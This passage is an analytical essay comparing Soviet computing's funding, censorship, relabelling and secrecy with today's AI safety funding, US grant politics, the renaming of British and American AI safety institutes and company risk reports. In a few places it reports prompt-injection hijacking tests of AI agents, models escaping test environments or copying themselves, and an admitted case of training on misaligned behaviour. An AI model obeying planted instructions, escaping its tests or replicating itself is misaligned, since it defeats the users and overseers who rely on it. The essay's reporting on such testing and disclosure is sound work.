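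Peters sides with Graham. He compares Stalin's period, when funding was ample, with Khrushchev's, when scientists gained some intellectual freedom, and suggests that Soviet science may have accomplished more in the earlier one. His examples include Nikolai Semyonov, Igor Tamm, Leonid Kantorovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, who did pioneering work under Stalin and later won Nobel Prizes. These examples are weak evidence about the defence laboratories, because all four did their prize-winning work mainly before the war, so the special committees of the late 1940s cannot have paid for it. Graham's broader claim still stands, because Stalin's government had also funded science in the 1930s.

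It is hard to decide between the two views from the history of computing, because the favoured laboratories had both money and protection for the same reason. Similarly, physicists at the Academy reportedly stopped an ideological purge of quantum mechanics and relativity in 1949 by pointing out that bomb designers needed both theories. The historian Nikolai Krementsov thinks that if the superpowers had competed in biological rather than nuclear weapons, the geneticists would probably have survived and the physicists might have been purged. Others give more credit to the physicists' political skill or to luck.

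The cases where either money or freedom was scarce are more informative. Lebedev and Bruk had some freedom and very little money, and each produced a working computer with fewer than thirty people. Neither could have met the demand for calculation without the state's resources, and Bruk needed Sobolev's help even to find parts. Lysenko's biology, by contrast, had the state's full support, and its opponents could not criticise it openly. Lysenko rejected modern genetics, and no amount of funding could make up for that. Graham's conclusion is convincing for fields where the authorities paid for results and left the content alone, but much less so for those where they decided the content in advance.

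*Academic Freedom and Innovation* (David Audretsch and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2024) compared ratings of academic freedom with patents in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. It estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in academic freedom, a typical difference in the ratings, raised patent applications by 41% and citations from later patents, a rough sign of quality, by 29%.

These effects are large, but they do not refute Graham. A country that frees its universities often opens its economy and courts at about the same time, and a statistical comparison can only partly separate these changes. The ratings of academic freedom depend on experts' judgements, some of them about conditions many decades ago. Patents are a particularly poor measure of Soviet achievement, because Soviet inventors usually received state certificates instead of ordinary patents, and a secret missile computer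 would produce neither a public patent nor a citation. The study gives a reason to expect that controlling scholars reduces innovation on average, but it cannot show how a well-funded laboratory inside an unfree country will perform.

### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety researchers depend on AI companies, private donors and governments for funding. The companies probably spend the most, since they employ large safety teams and own the most powerful computers, but they do not publish safety budgets in a form that allows comparison.

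In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that closely resembles the Soviet commission's advice. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". After OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with it, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

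In both cases somebody set aside a fifth of the computing power for work that was not urgent to the organisation, and people with more urgent work took most of it. But OpenAI made its promise publicly, so outsiders could hold the company to it. Leike could also complain in public and move to a competitor, Anthropic, while Soviet astronomers could do neither.

Companies have reason to pay for research that makes their products reliable, stops customers from misusing them or satisfies regulators. They have less reason to pay for work that is likely to conclude that they should delay a product. This tendency has exceptions, such as OpenAI's report that its models had escaped from their test environments. Companies also control access to their unreleased models, so even a university researcher with a grant needs their permission to examine one.

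Companies also pay for some outside research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in a fund of just over $10 million for independent researchers. Open Philanthropy has been the largest private source of grants. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

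A donor of this kind can support work that has no commercial use and no ministry has asked for. It paid for research on loss of control when few others would. But its staff also choose which dangers deserve attention, and they have tended to favour possible catastrophes over the everyday harms that concern many of the field's critics. A researcher who disagrees with the donor's main assumptions may have trouble finding other funding. The critics' worry about a small circle with shared beliefs is most serious here, because a few grantmakers can shape what a whole field studies without attacking anyone.

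Governments began funding AI safety research later. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners that included a Canadian government institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business. The American sums were smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for an AI safety institute within the government's standards agency. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, awarded $10.9 million for work on safe AI in 2023 through a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy. These figures cover different periods and purposes, and adding them would count some money twice.

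Government bodies can test models for dangers that involve secret knowledge, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, but they tend to focus on risks that matter to national security, and their priorities can change after an election. An AI safety researcher who loses one funder can try others, perhaps in another country, whereas the Soviet government was the only possible funder of a large computer. But where AI research needs the newest models and very large amounts of computing power, a handful of companies hold a position closer to that of the Soviet commission, because they decide who gets time on the machines and also need them for their own work.

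### Political approval of American grants

The strongest recent attempt to bring research money under political control covers all American science. President Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* on 7 August 2025. He wrote that every tax dollar should improve American lives or advance American interests, but that grant money often did neither. His examples included drag shows in Ecuador and training doctoral students in critical race theory. He also cited a 2024 claim that more than a quarter of new NSF grants had gone to diversity, equity and inclusion.

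In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed writing this approach into the rules for all federal grants, in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). American agencies usually ask specialists to judge the scientific merit of a proposal. They would still do so under the proposed rules, but the head of each agency would also choose senior political appointees to review every discretionary award (one for which the agency selects the recipient) before the agency issued it. The appointees would check that each award was consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*.

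Under a more demanding test, the appointees would have to consider whether an award would "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The specialists' advice would not bind them. Agencies could also end a grant at their own discretion after the work had begun. Vergano (2026) notes in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that courts had earlier found the administration's sudden termination of thousands of grants illegal. The proposal would also allow collaboration with foreign scientists only case by case.

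The administration bases its argument on democratic accountability. Taxpayers provide the money, and voters can remove a president but not a panel of professors. Specialists can judge which of two chemistry proposals is better, but they have no special authority to say how much the country should spend on chemistry. They may also favour their own field or people who share their views. OMB argues that under President Biden a "woke" agenda steered grants towards certain identity groups. If so, politics was already affecting the awards, and a named appointee would at least be accountable for them. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, by the law firm Wiley, lists OMB's stated aims as better transparency and oversight, a clearer legal status for the rules and less work for recipients. The Defense of Freedom Institute (2026), a conservative policy group, fully supported the proposal in a public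 comment, calling it a return to decisions based on merit.

Political priorities have long shaped American research funding as well. Gerovitch notes that historians of the Cold War describe the United States government, too, as a dominant patron that funded fields according to their usefulness for defence. Congress and presidents have always chosen among fields such as cancer research and space telescopes, and could hardly avoid doing so.

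The problem is that the proposal applies political priorities to individual awards. An appointee who knows little about a subject could overrule people who have spent their careers on it, without having to show that they had made a mistake. The power to end a grant at any time would matter most for long projects. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports the objection of David Miller, a physicist who helped search for the Higgs boson. Such experiments take decades to build and depend on steady cooperation between countries, and Miller expects they would continue without American leadership.

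Vergano quotes Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who warned that industries with political connections would gain "a functional veto" over research that might reveal the risks of their products. A university study of how AI systems evade human control would be research of this kind. The president has called the fear of AI taking over a hoax, so an appointee might well decide that such a study did not advance the president's priorities, and would not need to comment on the quality of the science.

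Such a refusal would not necessarily be ideological in the narrow sense. Deciding that a subject is unimportant is different from judging it false because of who believes it. The Soviet commission that kept astronomers off the BESM did not object to astronomy itself. The result for researchers is much the same, though, and a refusal based on priority is harder to contest because better evidence cannot rebut it.

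We also cannot infer exactly what the administration's appointees would refuse from its hostility to the AI safety movement. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in making AI systems easier to interpret, control and rely on. An official could reject a proposal about AI takeover and accept one about reliable control of military AI, even if the two teams planned similar experiments. Soviet officials made much the same distinction when they paid for missile guidance and left Wiener's book in closed collections.

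The proposal has met a good deal of resistance. By July it had drawn almost half a million public responses, and opponents were already threatening to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). OMB had hoped to issue the final rule by 1 October, according to AACOM's *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant Rules* (2026), a notice from an association of medical colleges. In September Congress temporarily blocked OMB from issuing it. The block expires on 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule.

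Individual agencies can act without waiting for OMB. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that agencies were copying parts of the proposal into their own policies. They named the NSF, NASA and the departments of Education, Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development. Later that month the NSF, the agency on the list that matters most to university research on AI, dropped its plan to follow OMB. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026) described the decision as a retreat, and the "for Now" in its title leaves open the possibility that the agency will change its mind again.

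## How researchers kept working by renaming their work

Military funding gave Soviet computer engineers staff, buildings and vacuum tubes, but they also needed American ideas, which were harder to justify under the two slogans, "overtake and surpass" and "criticize and destroy". Borrowing from the West was politically risky, but Gerovitch points out that ignoring Western work was risky too, because it could look like a deliberate attempt to slow Soviet science. Soviet writers dismissed Western theories as bourgeois nonsense while also claiming that Russians had thought of them first. Officials distrusted Soviet scientists and tended to back a new idea only after the West had recognised it. Yet they also suspected that Western reports contained deliberate false leads, because they assumed nobody would publish a valuable idea.

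Some scientists used "criticize and destroy" against their rivals. In July 1948 Lysenko gave a speech that condemned genetics as a Western doctrine that was idealistic, reactionary and sterile. Stalin edited the text himself, changing "bourgeois" theories to "idealistic" or "reactionary" ones and "Soviet" biology to "scientific" biology. These changes made a judgement about a theory's origin read more like a judgement about its truth.

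Scientists who wanted to use Western theories had to argue that the theories were politically neutral. They could draw on official Marxism, which treated science both as a product of social and economic forces and as objective truth about nature. Lysenko's side stressed the social forces, while the physicists and mathematicians stressed the objective truth.

### A neutral core and a disposable shell

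Gerovitch uses the term "de-ideologization" for the researchers' strategy of presenting their work as a neutral technical tool to protect it from political attack. They divided a Western theory into a core of objective knowledge and a shell of philosophy, so that they could criticise the shell as harshly as anyone wished and go on using the core.

The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov set out the strategy most clearly, in articles for the popular magazine *Priroda* ("Nature") in 1951 and 1952. He began by claiming that the content of scientific knowledge was "independent from the social system or ideology". In his view, society affected only the general cultural meaning of scientific ideas, so the same mathematical theory would receive different philosophical interpretations in different countries.

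Aleksandrov then attacked the interpretations he found in the West. He condemned David Hilbert's formalism, which looked for the foundations of mathematics in logical consistency, and L. E. J. Brouwer's intuitionism, which looked for them in the mathematician's own intuition. Both, he wrote, cut mathematics off from material reality and practice. He argued that Soviet mathematicians faced no such danger, because Marxism was scientific and had to agree with the objective content of science. "In a socialist society, a crisis of science is impossible", he declared. He concluded that Soviet mathematicians should go on developing formal logic and formal calculi, because consistency made mathematical theories powerful instruments.

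After condemning Hilbert's philosophy, Aleksandrov recommended much the same technical work that Hilbert's followers were doing. His claim that Marxism must agree with sound science sounds like a profession of loyalty, but it also implies that nobody can use Marxism to overturn a sound result, and mathematicians are best placed to judge which results are sound.

The strategy's weakness was that no agreed test separated core from shell, so the side that won one dispute would also gain the right to judge the next. Physicists at the Academy kept the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, and distanced themselves from the Copenhagen interpretation associated with Niels Bohr. But they disagreed with militant philosophers about Bohr's principle of complementarity, according to which the wave and particle descriptions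 exclude each other and physics needs both. The philosophers put complementarity in the shell and called it idealistic and therefore false, while the physicists put it in the core and gave it a materialist reading.

### Prefaces, titles and single words

Computer specialists applied the strategy to American books. In 1954 the chief physics editor of the Foreign Literature Publishing House reported that editors had to use prefaces and comments to protect Soviet readers from "alien ideology". The specialists wrote introductions that condemned the authors' errors and then printed the technical text. Most of these translations came out within two years of the originals. Dmitrii Panov, who edited the 1952 translation of *High-Speed Computing Devices*, told readers that he had cut the "dubious analogies between people and machines".

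Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" received more drastic treatment. Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had shown in 1948 that every communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as the user likes. For a common type of noisy channel, the maximum is C = W log₂(1 + S/N), where W is the range of frequencies the channel carries, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 cycles per second and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can transmit at most about 30,000 binary digits per second. Calculating this requires no opinion about minds or societies, so the technical content of Shannon's work really could be separated from the ideology.

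The 1953 Russian version was titled "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In the preface, its editor, Nikolai Zheleznov, attacked Wiener and others for discussing the "channel capacity" of the human brain, and called cybernetics a pseudoscience of "reactionaries and philosophizing ignoramuses". He denounced these admirers of the theory in order to save it, complaining that they had cast a shadow on work of great scientific and practical importance.

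Some of this criticism could have been sincere. Shannon himself complained in 1956 that information theory had become a fashion and was being applied too freely in fields such as psychology and economics. But the new title was misleading. Shannon's theory covers pulses of light as well as electrical signals, and a biologist searching a Soviet catalogue for work on communication would have had no reason to open a book about electrical engineering.

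Specialists also changed individual words:

| Suspect term | Soviet substitute | What made it suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Data | Wiener used it for brains and societies as well as machines |
| Computer memory | Storage | It suggested that machines remember as people do |
| Servomechanism | Tracking device | It was the cyberneticists' model of feedback in living things |

In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to also avoid the phrase "logical operations", because logical reasoning belonged to the philosophers. In 1954 the engineer Eduard Meerovich argued that saying "storage" or "depot" instead of "memory" would make Wiener's analogies impossible, but the words "would still have the same meaning". This was true for someone designing a machine. British engineers commonly called a computer's memory its "store", for no political reason.

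It is hard to tell how many specialists believed what they wrote. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and Keldysh called comparisons between computers and the brain "totally absurd". Newspaper readers would not see the report, but officials would, so it could reflect either conviction or caution. According to Kurek's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, leading scientists, including Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevskii, who worked on Lebedev's first computer, denounced Wiener in print while praising their own research. Kurek exaggerates, however, in writing that Agapov's article suddenly made computer research treasonous, because the government had ordered its two large machines four months earlier and did not cancel them.

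When the American Mathematical Society had a large Soviet survey of mathematics translated, the editors also left out some of the political passages, which they regarded as inessential. A seminar at the Academy's Mathematical Institute had discussed the survey's introduction in March 1954. One participant wanted less about Americans, because there was "no progressive science or progressive music in America now". Another replied that most American mathematicians came from ordinary families and did not represent Wall Street. The book appeared in 1956 with a passage on the ideological crisis of mathematics under capitalism, followed by praise for the West's "brilliant developments" in mathematical logic.

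### What the strategy cost

Wiener's *Cybernetics* did not appear in Russian until 1958, ten years after the original. Specialists had protected computer technology by giving up the idea that control works similarly in machines and animals. An editor could cut remarks about brains from a hardware manual without losing much, but that idea was the main subject of Wiener's book, and little would have been left to publish without it.

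They also contributed to the case against cybernetics. Agapov and Iaroshevskii had attacked a book they had not read, but Zheleznov's preface was written by someone who understood the mathematics. Anyone who later wanted to defend Wiener would have to explain why competent engineers had called his science a fraud.

Renaming did the most harm by narrowing the definition of the computer. Specialists presented it as a giant calculator for mathematical physics and played down its use for processing economic data or modelling living things. Gerovitch argues that this affected their research as well as their vocabulary, because they ignored ideas that might have caused trouble. Someone who thinks of a computer as a fast adding machine has little reason to ask whether it could keep a factory's records or simulate a nerve.

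Events at Isaak Bruk's laboratory support this argument. One of the few English copies of *Cybernetics* in the country reached his staff, and several who read it began to think more broadly about computers. They included Kartsev and Matiukhin, the engineers who spoke up in 1954 for nonmilitary uses of computers.

Neither man got the chance to do much about it. In 1957 Matiukhin joined a group building a Soviet version of SAGE, the American network of computers for air defence, and he later became chief designer of many military computers and networks. Late that year Kartsev took charge of the M-4, a radar-control computer, and he later designed a supercomputer for the system that warned of missile attack. By then Soviet authors had been defending cybernetics in print for two years, so the condemnation alone cannot explain why the two men spent their careers on weapons. The armed forces wanted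 experienced designers as much as computer time. When Bruk's laboratory did turn to economics at the end of the decade, it proposed a price reform in which computers would calculate "optimal" prices.

### From safety to security in Britain

Scientists in freer countries also describe their work differently to suit the occasion. Gerovitch cites the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who found that scientists insist on the purity of science when their independence is at stake and emphasise its practical uses when they need money. The historian Jessica Wang describes how American scientists after the war, under pressure from anti-communists, spoke less about civil liberties and bargained more with government agencies, often presenting their projects as answers to the Soviet threat.

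The new names of government AI bodies fit this American pattern better than the Soviet one. Soviet engineers picked their own substitutes, such as "storage", which made computing sound politically neutral. Ministers chose the new names, and the word "security" ties AI research to national defence.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and added a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

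Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. He added that other parts of his department dealt with discrimination through schemes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that day, saying that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it.

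Kyle was wrong about the institute's original remit but closer to the truth about its work. As eWeek points out, the government founded the institute in 2023 to explore "all the risks". Ministers said then that these ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. But the institute's first test results, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, whether models could act on their own, and how easily users could get around safeguards, but not bias. The renaming removed a subject that the institute had promised to study but had not made a priority.

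Research on loss of control continued and then grew. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves", not only from people who misused them. Five months later the institute opened its £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered tests of whether models could copy themselves. It also covered people's use of AI for emotional support, which has little to do with national security. In late 2026 the institute was still testing new models for signs that they might escape control.

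Kyle may also have wanted a name that the American government would like. Three days before he announced the change, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kyle did not mention this motive in any of his official explanations, so it remains a guess. If it is right, the new name served the same purpose as a Soviet preface but required a much smaller concession, since nobody had to denounce anyone.

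### New words in Washington

The American institute was part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also ran a consortium that grew to more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked them to contribute, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive on ideological bias was beginning to reach NIST's scientists and their partners.

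On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said these standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that CAISI would keep AI systems secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

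The centre's listed duties were to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Testing models before release was already established practice. In 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute had arranged access to new models from two companies. In mid-2026 MeriTalk still described CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

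CAISI kept testing AI agents for the same weakness after its name changed, but the tests became part of a contest between the United States and China. The weakness is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. The institute published research on hijacking in January 2025, before the change of name. That September it ran hijacking tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on American models. CAISI also measured how often the Chinese models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

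The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented some central topics of safety research as military research. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a given output, control research aims to keep a model within the limits people set, and robustness research tries to make it reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. The plan's reason, quoted by Breaking Defense, was that unpredictable models are hard to use "where lives are at stake".

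Supporters of AI safeguards welcomed this part of the plan. ARI, an advocacy group, considered it central to the plan, and LawAI, a legal research institute, expected the proposed research to help secure advanced models. A method that reveals why a model misidentified a target might also reveal that it was deceiving its supervisors. But CSET stressed that the plan's main measures were only proposals and focused on the near term. The plan also asked NIST to remove certain subjects from its guidance on AI risk.

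By late 2026 the consortium's vocabulary had changed again. In May NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and made its aim to promote innovation and adoption. NIST's list of requested expertise, last updated in October, no longer includes safety, fairness, "trustworthy" AI, "responsible" AI or red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), all of which were on the original 2023 list. The new list keeps interpretability and testing methods and adds "security vulnerabilities".

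Looking for security vulnerabilities in an AI system probably involves some red-teaming, so this substitution resembles replacing "memory" with "storage". Fairness has no substitute on the list, but one of the consortium's six working groups has "Bias Effects" in its name. The group works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. Bias seems to have kept its place because those analysts need accurate answers, much as Soviet physicists kept relativity because bomb designers needed it.

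The agreement also limits members to an approved statement when they publicize the consortium, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The statement describes the goal as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". In 2024 NIST had spoken of "safe and trustworthy AI innovation". The rule covers publicity about the consortium and doesn't ban members from discussing safety elsewhere.

### A grander word for the whole field

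Trump then renamed AI itself "super intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported his announcement on 22 September that official documents would use the new term. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had signed the order and given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" in its list, but still asks applicants about their "AI expertise" in the form underneath. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI", even though Trump had called people who did not use his term "the enemy".

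Soviet engineers had chosen duller words to claim less for their machines, whereas Trump's term makes AI sound more capable. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical system that would surpass human abilities across almost every field, and many warnings about loss of control are about such a system. If the government uses the word for an ordinary chatbot, an official who wants to warn about the hypothetical system will need another name for it. Nothing suggests that Trump intended this. He called the term more accurate, and added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and needed a little care.

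### Better focus or hidden loss

Defenders of the new names can argue that "safety" had come to cover too much. It could mean preventing rude answers, unfair hiring decisions or human extinction, and no single team could be expert in all of these. A security institute can ask narrower questions, such as whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent, and it can consult government scientists who know the secret details. A more acceptable name may also keep an institution alive. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the American renaming as continuing the institute's "core mission" with bipartisan support. An administration that disliked the word "safety" could have closed the institute, but it kept the testing programme.

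Critics think the change of focus was itself a loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the British institute had shifted significantly away from ethical questions, though it exaggerated in describing the new mission as a fight against cyber threats. AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the AI industry, objected to the British institute's closer ties with the Ministry of Defence, arguing that advanced AI in defence creates security risks of its own because it is vulnerable to cyber attack. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the American centre would still examine safety but pay more attention to AI's commercial potential.

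The word "security" also suggests an enemy, such as a criminal, a spy or a hostile state. Researchers can describe loss of control as a security problem by treating the model itself as the possible adversary. Everyday harms fit badly because there is no enemy behind an unfair hiring system or a medical chatbot that confidently gives bad advice. Economics and biology had a similar problem fitting into a definition of the computer as a calculator.

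Kyle answered that other officials would look after fairness, but they had much less to spend. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023. That same year, the government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. Kyle's department also did other work on fairness, so the two sums are not a full comparison, but they suggest that ministers considered the institute's subject more urgent.

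The loss in the United States is harder to estimate. The consortium had been quiet for some time before it took its new name, and NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had never released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much work on fairness the members had done before NIST deleted the word from their agreement in March 2025.

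## How honest assessments travelled in secret, and what secrecy cost

The engineers who chose their words carefully in print could be much franker in private. In October 1947 Mikhail Lavrent'ev told a general meeting of the Academy that Soviet mathematicians had caught up with the West in the basic branches of mathematics but had to make much greater efforts in "machine mathematics". He was blunter with his own staff in September 1950, when he estimated the lag at 10 to 15 years and showed them photographs of a new American military computer.

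According to Gerovitch, a secret 1952 report by Sergei Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh counted 3 large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union. The Americans had 11 in operation and were building 10 more. Lebedev and Keldysh called for urgent measures to close the gap.

In the same report, they dismissed comparisons between computers and the brain, as the newspapers did. They could safely be frank about the number of machines because the government wanted more of them, and a large American lead was a good argument for spending money. Defending Wiener's ideas would have brought them no money and might have got them into trouble. An official who read the report would learn how far behind the country was, but not much about whether the ideas the press ridiculed had any merit.

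Another frank report came from the armed forces. Aksel' Berg, an engineer and vice admiral, had regularly received intelligence on American electronics in the 1940s. When he became deputy minister of defence in charge of radar in 1953, he asked a subordinate, Anatolii Kitov, to report on Western computing. Kitov's report was enthusiastic, and Berg, who already respected American electronics, could pay for what it recommended. The ministry quickly set up three military computing centres and equipped them with the first mass-produced STRELA computers.

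### A textbook from published sources

People outside these circles had much less access to the facts. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed the department of computing machines at the Moscow Mechanical Institute, sent a publisher the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Glavlit, the agency that kept state secrets out of print, blocked publication, although the proofs were ready. After two years Maiorov appealed to the science department of the Party's Central Committee. He explained that all his material came from open Soviet and foreign publications and that he had left out the designs of Soviet machines. He thought the censors were simply afraid "that something might happen".

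The science department asked the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction for its opinion. The Ministry, which was then building the STRELA, agreed that the book could be published, but only as a classified publication of the Military Publishing House. The Party officials accepted this, so the textbook, which was meant for students, was restricted to people with security clearance.

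In the year Maiorov submitted his manuscript, the main Soviet mathematical journal published a complete outline of the stored-program computer, drawn from Western sources. Moscow State University based its first programming course on a Russian translation of a Western survey, which had appeared in a journal of rocket technology in 1952. Soviet students could learn about computers more easily from foreign authors than from their own professors. A censor could still have had a sensible reason for caution, because an author's choice of foreign designs might show a spy which ones Soviet engineers were copying.

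Secrecy also divided the people who built the machines. The Academy's institute and the Ministry's design bureau were working on the same problem, yet each kept much of what it learned to itself. In 1955 an engineer at the institute was still complaining that he and his colleagues knew more about research abroad than about the bureau's work. Each team must have spent time on problems the other had already solved.

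### Two complaints about one article

In August 1951 Lavrent'ev complained to the Central Committee that an article on computing in a major Soviet newspaper would lead a well-informed foreign reader to conclude that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind the United States. He called this "the wrong impression", but it was close to the estimate he had given his own staff eleven months earlier. Perhaps he believed the gap had since narrowed, because Lebedev's first computer was almost finished. He may also have thought the gap was a matter for Soviet engineers and their government, not for foreigners.

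The following month the minister of machine-building, Petr Parshin, complained to Glavlit that the same article revealed too much. He also objected to coverage of his ministry's calculating machines on radio and television and in cinemas, and claimed that all of it was "objectively aimed at divulging state secrets". He asked for and got a ban on any publication or broadcast about calculating machines without the ministry's knowledge.

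Gerovitch connects these quarrels with the race between the two computer projects. The first machine completed would go into mass production, so the Ministry had a reason to hide its technical details from the Academy and to keep the Academy's successes out of the newspapers. He concludes that officials sometimes used secrecy to fight rival agencies, as well as to guard against spies.

He has no document in which a Ministry official admits this, and he presents the motive as likely rather than proven. Parshin may have sincerely feared espionage, since his computer was meant for weapons designers. The Academy had its own interest in openness, because it wanted to show that its BESM was better than the STRELA. But the procedure was unfair whatever the Ministry's motive. In both the Maiorov case and a later dispute over the BESM, the Party asked the Ministry whether to release information and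 followed its advice, which let the Ministry decide what its competitor could publish.

The later dispute began in July 1954, when the Academy declassified the BESM's existence and basic specifications. The Academy soon showed the machine to a delegation from India and asked the Central Committee for permission to announce it in the Soviet media. The Ministry objected that only a special state commission could declassify a computer, and the Party postponed the announcement.

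In December Dmitrii Panov, deputy director of the Academy's computer institute, sent the Central Committee a classified report against this policy. He argued that pretending to have no electronic computers was almost like pretending to have no railways or electricity, and that nobody abroad would believe it. He also used the fear of spies to argue against the Ministry. If the Soviet Union kept silent, he wrote, its East European allies would ask the West for help with their own computers, and Western spies would get into their laboratories.

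Panov's report had little effect for almost a year. In October 1955, at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, Soviet delegates officially announced for the first time that their country had high-speed digital computers. They gave some specifications of the BESM and of a newer machine, the URAL. The Soviet press reported the news only afterwards, so foreign specialists heard it before Soviet citizens did.

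Gerovitch thinks that silence and clearance requirements kept civilians away from computers more effectively than the shortage of machines or the suspicion of cybernetics. An economist couldn't ask for time on a computer he didn't know existed. After Darmstadt, the BESM was no longer a secret, but the shortage alone was enough to leave civilian scientists with very little time on it. Secrecy probably did more damage in the years before, when biologists and economists might otherwise have been learning what to ask for.

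### Who hears frank findings about AI

AI companies also write private and public versions of some assessments, but more people can see the private versions than could see the secret Soviet ones, and the public versions contain far more than Soviet newspapers did. Companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. Its August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed earlier.

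Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses other admissions in the document. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources work without monitoring or restrictions. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these mistakes themselves. But the company chose which mistakes to include, so admitting some does not prove that it disclosed them all.

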